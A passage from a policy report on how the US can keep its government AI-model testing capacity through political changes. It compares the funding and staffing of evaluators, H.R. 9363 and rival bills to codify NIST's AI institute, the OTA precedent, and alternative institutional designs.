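A private partner can also lose its independence for reasons unrelated to politics. In February 2025 the US institute chose Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models, as its first approved outside evaluator. Developers would be able to have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. Four months later Meta, which makes its own models, bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. Google and OpenAI soon moved work away from Scale. Meta's competitors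 now had a reason not to give Scale access to their unreleased models, however good its tests were.

### Where testers go when they leave

When a tester leaves an agency, the field can still keep that person's skill. Most people who joined the US and UK institutes came from companies and independent groups. Paul Christiano came from the non-profit that produced METR, and Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the UK institute. People have also moved the other way. Conrad Stosz, who had led policy work at the US institute, went to Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic.

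Staff from the programmes cut in 2025 took similar routes out of government. Goetzel notes that people from 18F and the US Digital Service have set up non-profits and consulting firms, sometimes using software they had released as open source while in government. Madeleine Short Fabic, who had published research on the health surveys while at USAID, was working for the contractor ICF by 2026 and helping to plan the surveys' future. ICF thus kept knowledge that the government had lost when it closed USAID.

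How much a government can still use its former testers depends on where they go. Those who join an independent group can publish their results and take government contracts, but if they join an AI company, the company owns their results and can keep them private. In either case, they normally lose access to classified work when they leave, and the colleagues who stay may not have time to learn which secret tests were worth keeping.

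Outside groups can serve as a reserve only if people move back into government as well as out of it. If experienced testers take Collin Burns's removal as a warning, a later administration could restore the US institute's budget and still struggle to hire. Government pay, slow security checks and uncertainty about the next election would make hiring even harder.

### One public funder, several funders or none

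Outside bodies that depended on one public funder did badly. Natcast closed, and the surveys stopped at once when USAID withdrew, even though other governments and UN agencies had paid for part of them. MITRE would have stopped adding to the flaw catalogue the next day if CISA had not changed course. The catalogue has since been stable, but it still depends on CISA's continued support, so its position is not very different from Natcast's.

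Having several funders helped when they could make separate decisions. The surveys now depend on a foundation, several other donors and the host countries, so no single government can end all their funding. MITRE's many federal customers are less independent of one another, as its layoffs in 2025 showed. Some British grants are less exposed to one government's decisions than they look, because the UK institute's Alignment Project draws on foreign, charitable and company money. But having several funders cannot preserve a team if each contributes only on condition that the others do.

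Groups that took little or no public money had the steadiest record through the two changes of party. Almost all the leading evaluators have had some involvement with governments, and even METR's predecessor worked with Britain's Taskforce in 2023, but METR's funding is nearly independent of government. Donations allowed it to keep a specialised team while NIST employees were expecting dismissal.

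The choice of METR and Apollo as examples also favors private funding. Both had won the trust of donors and leading developers before the elections, while groups that never raised enough money left few published results to compare. Raising money in AI has also been unusually easy since 2023, so the record does not show what would happen to donor-funded testing teams in a long downturn. Donors also have no obligation to the government, so if a ministry lost its own testers and wanted METR to examine a new American model, it would need METR to agree, the developer to provide the model, and someone on its own staff who could understand the results.

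## Bills and proposals to make testing capacity last

Members of Congress wrote at least four bills or proposals in 2026 that would establish the US institute in law. Any of them would make the institute harder to abolish, but none would give its director a fixed term or require it to publish its own test results. Developers could also still refuse to let it test their models under all four.

### What H.R. 9363 would do

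Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. It would write the existing institute into statute, so that abolishing it would take a new law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text prepared for that vote, keeps the institute inside NIST and renames it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would again have the initials CAISI.

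Most of the duties match what the institute does now. It would make voluntary agreements with developers to test for risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would evaluate models from the United States and from adversaries such as China, and help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards. It would have no power to regulate. NIST would define which AI systems the institute covers and could update the definition, so the law would not be limited to the concerns Congress had when it passed it.

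The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, would appoint the institute's head, who would need relevant experience but would have no protection from removal. An administration could still drop a director after four days, as it did Collin Burns. The head would gain a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That access would have been useful in June 2026, when the president's order on dangerous hacking abilities gave the institute a small part.

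Congress may not be able to offer much more protection than that. In Seila Law v. CFPB (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president remove the single head of an independent agency only for good cause. Older cases give Congress more room to limit the removal of junior officers whom a department head appoints. A fixed term for the institute's director might therefore survive a challenge, and it would at least make a removal more noticeable.

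The director "may" release evaluations where the director thinks it appropriate, which would formally move the decision to the institute. But White House officials who wanted another halt like the one in June 2026 could press the director, whom the commerce secretary can replace. Companies could also veto the release of information they had supplied. The institute's own scores are arguably not company information, but a developer that had lent an unreleased model could easily dispute that.

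The bill lets the secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. The cap is badly drafted because it applies to appointments under "this subsection", which also covers the institute's ordinary employees. A strict reader could conclude that the whole institute may have only 15 people. Obernolte evidently thought the cap covered only the experts, and offered an amendment to remove it.

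Obernolte also offered an amendment to raise the authorization from $20 million a year, which he called "insufficient", to $100 million. He withdrew both amendments, conceding that nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher sum and promised to work on it later, Roll Call reports. In Transformer's slightly different account, a House rule stopped the amendments before Obernolte could formally introduce them. The rule limits how much a bill can authorize, and the limit here is currently $20 million. This would explain why the committee kept the lower figure even though it seemed to want more money.

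The $20 million would run from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but the section creating the institute would expire five years after enactment. The full House has apparently not voted on the bill. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters would have to introduce it again.

### Three other texts

Obernolte also wrote a much larger draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a House bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026). The Senate text, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, comes from a Republican and a Democrat (Young and Cantwell, 2026).

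| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft | Lieu's bill | Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Commerce appoints; no fixed term | Commerce appoints; no fixed term | NIST's director or a designee | NIST's director; no separate post |
| Publication | Optional | Summaries of outside audits required; own tests not mentioned | No specific right; anonymous complaints about scientific integrity | Optional, for aggregated and anonymised information |
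| Money authorized | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | $10 million for 2027 | None in the section on the institute |
| Outside evaluators | Consultation | Licensed auditors | Consortium | Consortium and shared test facilities |
| Expires after | 5 years | 3 years | 6 years | No end date |

The Great American AI Act draft has the strongest financial protection. It would let the institute charge fees to licensed auditors and to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and spend the money without waiting for Congress. That would keep some testers employed through a budget fight. But the fees are optional, so a director who answered to a hostile commerce secretary could set none. They would also make the institute partly dependent on the companies it tests.

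Lieu's bill has weak funding provisions but does the most to help testers under pressure. It would let employees, outside partners and members of the public report breaches of scientific integrity anonymously, so a tester could complain if superiors suppressed a result. However, NIST's director would oversee the complaints system and also either head the institute or choose who does.

The Senate text would write the institute into NIST's founding law with no expiry date. It would also restrict a company's confidential material to that company and the institute. Read strictly, this rule would keep the material from White House officials, but also from the defence and energy specialists who now take part in the tests.

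The expiry dates matter because a protective law is most useful just after a change of president. If these texts became law in early 2027, the Great American AI Act's section would lapse about a year into the next presidency, H.R. 9363 would last until early 2032, and Lieu's bill would last until roughly the inauguration of 2033. The institute would not have to close on those dates, since Congress often keeps funding bodies whose authorization has run out, but it would have no more legal protection than it has today.

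### Money for 2027 and the next Congress

H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. For fiscal 2027, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended "up to $15,000,000". Part of that would pay for a new grant programme on securing AI chips and verifying where they are. The institute had about $15 million in 2026, including its loan from the modernization fund, so the House figure would leave slightly less for testing.

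The same committee recommended cutting NIST's overall budget by $547 million, or about 30%. The institute would keep its own budget, but it relies on NIST, its parent agency, for buildings, lawyers and hiring staff.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft bill in mid-November. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms. If Congress cannot agree and extends last year's funding levels, the institute would get about $10 million.

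The last column below applies the Institute for Progress's cost pattern, which earlier gave an estimate of 33 staff for 2026.

| Yearly amount | Where it comes from | Staff it might support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's 2026 ceiling | 22 |
| $15 million | House committee's 2027 ceiling | 33 at most |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | 44 |
| $27 million | White House request for 2027 | 59 |
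| $100 million | Great American AI Act draft | 220 |

Democrats take over the majority in January, and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, has already asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). This probably helps the institute's budget but may not help H.R. 9363. Babin will have less power to keep his promise to revisit the funding once Republicans are in the minority.

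The bill will also have a lot of competition. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills in September. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, already had momentum, and a House Democrat wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to it (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee has her own framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Leading progressives want to go much further by banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). A new department might absorb the institute.

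Bundling support for the institute with more contested measures is another risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act draft would override many state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about advanced AI in return. In Transformer's assessment, the override left the draft with almost no chance in the current Congress because most Democrats found it too broad. The institute's supporters may do better with a small bill that few people have a reason to oppose.

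Trump can also veto any bill until January 2029. He would give up little by signing one that only codifies the institute, but a bill that ended the White House's control over publication decisions would need either his consent or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### What the Office of Technology Assessment shows about statutes

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied science and technology for Congress, had better legal protection than any of these proposals would give the institute. Its 1972 statute put it under a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and gave its director a six-year term. Congress closed the office in 1995 by ending its funding, without repealing the statute. Some Republicans, including Representative Amo Houghton, tried to save the office.

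The OTA statute is still in force, although the office no longer exists. In theory, Congress could revive it just by voting the money. House appropriators proposed $6 million for a restart in 2019, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. By then, Congress's audit office, GAO, had set up its own larger technology team. Former OTA staff had long since found other work, and their reports remained mainly as an archive.

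OTA is an imperfect comparison because it was part of Congress and was closed by Congress, whereas the main threat to the US institute in 2025 and 2026 came from the executive branch. A statute ought to give more protection against that threat, because a president cannot lawfully repeal one alone. But the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the foreign aid agency, in 2025 without waiting for a new law, even though the agency had a basis in a 1998 act of Congress.

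Transformer argues that codifying the institute would help protect it from political influence and stop a hostile administration from easily closing it. The claim about closure is reasonable, because a president would have to persuade Congress or risk a lawsuit to close a codified institute, and the delay might keep a team together. The claim about influence is much weaker, at least for H.R. 9363, because managers could still legally reassign testers, replace the director and leave reports unpublished.

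A statute does give members of Congress a list of duties against which to judge the institute. H.R. 9363 would require a yearly report on the institute's budget and any staffing gaps, which would make a loss of testers harder to hide. A statute might also help with recruitment, since a specialist deciding whether to leave an AI company would have more reason to expect a job at the institute to still exist in three years.

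### A larger in-house centre

The most detailed plan for expansion is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which calls the new body CAISI+. CAISI+ would have 80 to 150 technical staff and would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Setup and five years of operation would cost about $490 million to $1.05 billion, compared with the $100 million that H.R. 9363 would authorize over five years.

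Much of the setup money would be spent on secure computing. Some tests need a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and a government that holds them becomes a target for foreign spies. The memo proposes a core facility cut off from outside networks and secure enough to resist attacks by a hostile state. The facility could be small. The memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its Llama models.

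CAISI+ would help most with skilled staff, methods and computing. The plan includes special hiring powers, higher pay and, ideally, multiyear funding from Congress. Access to models would stay voluntary at first, although the memo recommends that the White House study whether the government needs powers to demand it. Freedom to report gets little attention. The director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could call emergency meetings, but the memo proposes neither a fixed term nor a right to publish.

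Obernolte's $100 million figure falls within the memo's range, so the plan has at least indirect support in Congress. The Federation argues that the country needs this capacity soon and that secure buildings take years to prepare.

But the memo's proposal would put nearly all of the government's expertise under one president and one budget. The earlier example of 30 specialists suggests that a bigger team on a single funding line is just as likely to disappear completely as a smaller one. The memo partly addresses this through outside reviews. GAO would review the centre after three years, and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, would judge its technical work. Good reviews would give the centre's defenders evidence to cite, but they are not much to rely on, because British executive agencies that met their targets were no safer than those that missed them.

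### A contractor-run centre with a long-term sponsor

The testers could instead work for a contractor in a federally funded research centre, as the scientists at Los Alamos do. Federal rules let the sponsoring agency sign an agreement for up to five years and renew it after reviewing whether it still needs the centre. The contractor can see secret and commercially sensitive material that an ordinary supplier cannot. NIST already sponsors one such centre for cybersecurity, run by MITRE.

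The arrangement protects staff from civil service pay limits, layoff rules and reclassification. It also suits methods and computing, because the Energy Department's laboratories, most of which contractors run, already have classified computers. The Federation of American Scientists has separately proposed a national AI laboratory like this. Young and Cantwell would have NIST and the Energy Department set up shared testing facilities with the national laboratories rather than create a new centre. Some of these facilities would be classified, for testing the most dangerous abilities. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving the institute to the Energy Department.

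A contractor-run testing centre could still lose funding. NASA's contractor-run Jet Propulsion Laboratory laid off about 530 people in February 2024 while it waited for Congress to settle the budget for a Mars mission. It did so despite having decades of history and a loyal sponsor, and without a change of president. A sponsor can also usually control what a centre publishes, so staff would have little more freedom to report than at NIST.

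Natcast closed despite a ten-year agreement, which is the obvious argument against trusting a long-term sponsor. Supporters could reply that Natcast was new and had only one customer, while an AI centre could start inside an established contractor and work for several agencies. This would protect the centre if one agency withdrew its support, but MITRE's layoffs in 2025 suggest it would help much less if a president turned against AI testing across all agencies.

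### A foundation for private money

Congress can charter a non-profit to raise private money for an agency's work, as it has done for the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A bipartisan bill of 2024, the EPIC Act, would have created one for NIST. The Federation of American Scientists mentions a NIST foundation only briefly, as a fallback if Congress provides too little money for CAISI+.

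A foundation could pay for visiting researchers, equipment or new test methods, and keep paying during a shutdown or a budget cut. It could not add to the institute's salaries, because a criminal statute bars outsiders from supplementing federal employees' pay for their government work. The testers it supported would have to be fellows or outside staff. If an administration closed the institute, the foundation might keep some of them together for a while, but they would have no access to secret information and no agreements with developers. Testers would be freer to report only on work that the foundation's own people could publish.

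The most serious problem with a foundation is who would fund it. The donors with the most money and the most interest in AI testing include AI companies and their investors, and taking their money would weaken trust in the results. The foundation could refuse gifts from developers and publish the names of all its donors. That would help, but it would leave fewer donors, and even the lowest estimate for CAISI+ is $67 million a year. Congress might also treat private gifts as a reason to provide less funding. A foundation therefore makes more sense as a source of emergency money than as the main budget.

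### A small core that directs several outside evaluators

In a mixed design, the government employs enough experts to handle secret tests, set standards and judge results, while several outside bodies do much of the other work. The Great American AI Act draft comes closest to this design. The institute would license independent verification organizations, set their rules on conflicts of interest, read their reports and revoke their licences if they broke the rules. These auditors would check whether a developer was following the law and whether its safety plans were good enough. According to Transformer, a developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice.

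Only this design, of the four, would do much to secure access to models, because the law would require developers to give auditors access. Staff and methods would also be spread across several employers, so a single budget cut could not remove them all. Freedom to report would be partly protected, because the institute would have to publish summaries of the auditors' findings but could redact them for national security, public safety or trade secrets.

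Better drafting could fix two weaknesses. The law would cover only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so a developer that reached the same ability with less computing would be exempt. And reviewing a company's safety plan takes different skills from attacking its model, so the auditors might not gain much red-teaming expertise unless the rules required them to do red teaming.

Conflict of interest is harder to fix. Developers would presumably choose and pay their auditors, who would have a reason to be lenient if they wanted repeat business. Obernolte and Trahan rely on licensing to prevent this. Losing a licence would be a severe penalty, but the threat works only if the institute can tell a careful audit from a careless one. That takes skilled people, whom a small core could easily lose. An approved evaluator can also quickly stop being independent, as Scale AI did when it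 sold a large stake to Meta.

The design also depends heavily on the core surviving. OTA had a similar structure, and its staff of about 200 relied on outside contractors and expert panels for much of their work. When Congress closed OTA, the outside experts kept their jobs and knowledge, but no office remained to commission studies from them and explain the results to legislators. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the section on the institute would expire after three years, along with the power to license auditors. A later Congress could avoid repeating OTA's problem by keeping licences, and the duty to admit an auditor, in force even if the institute closes.
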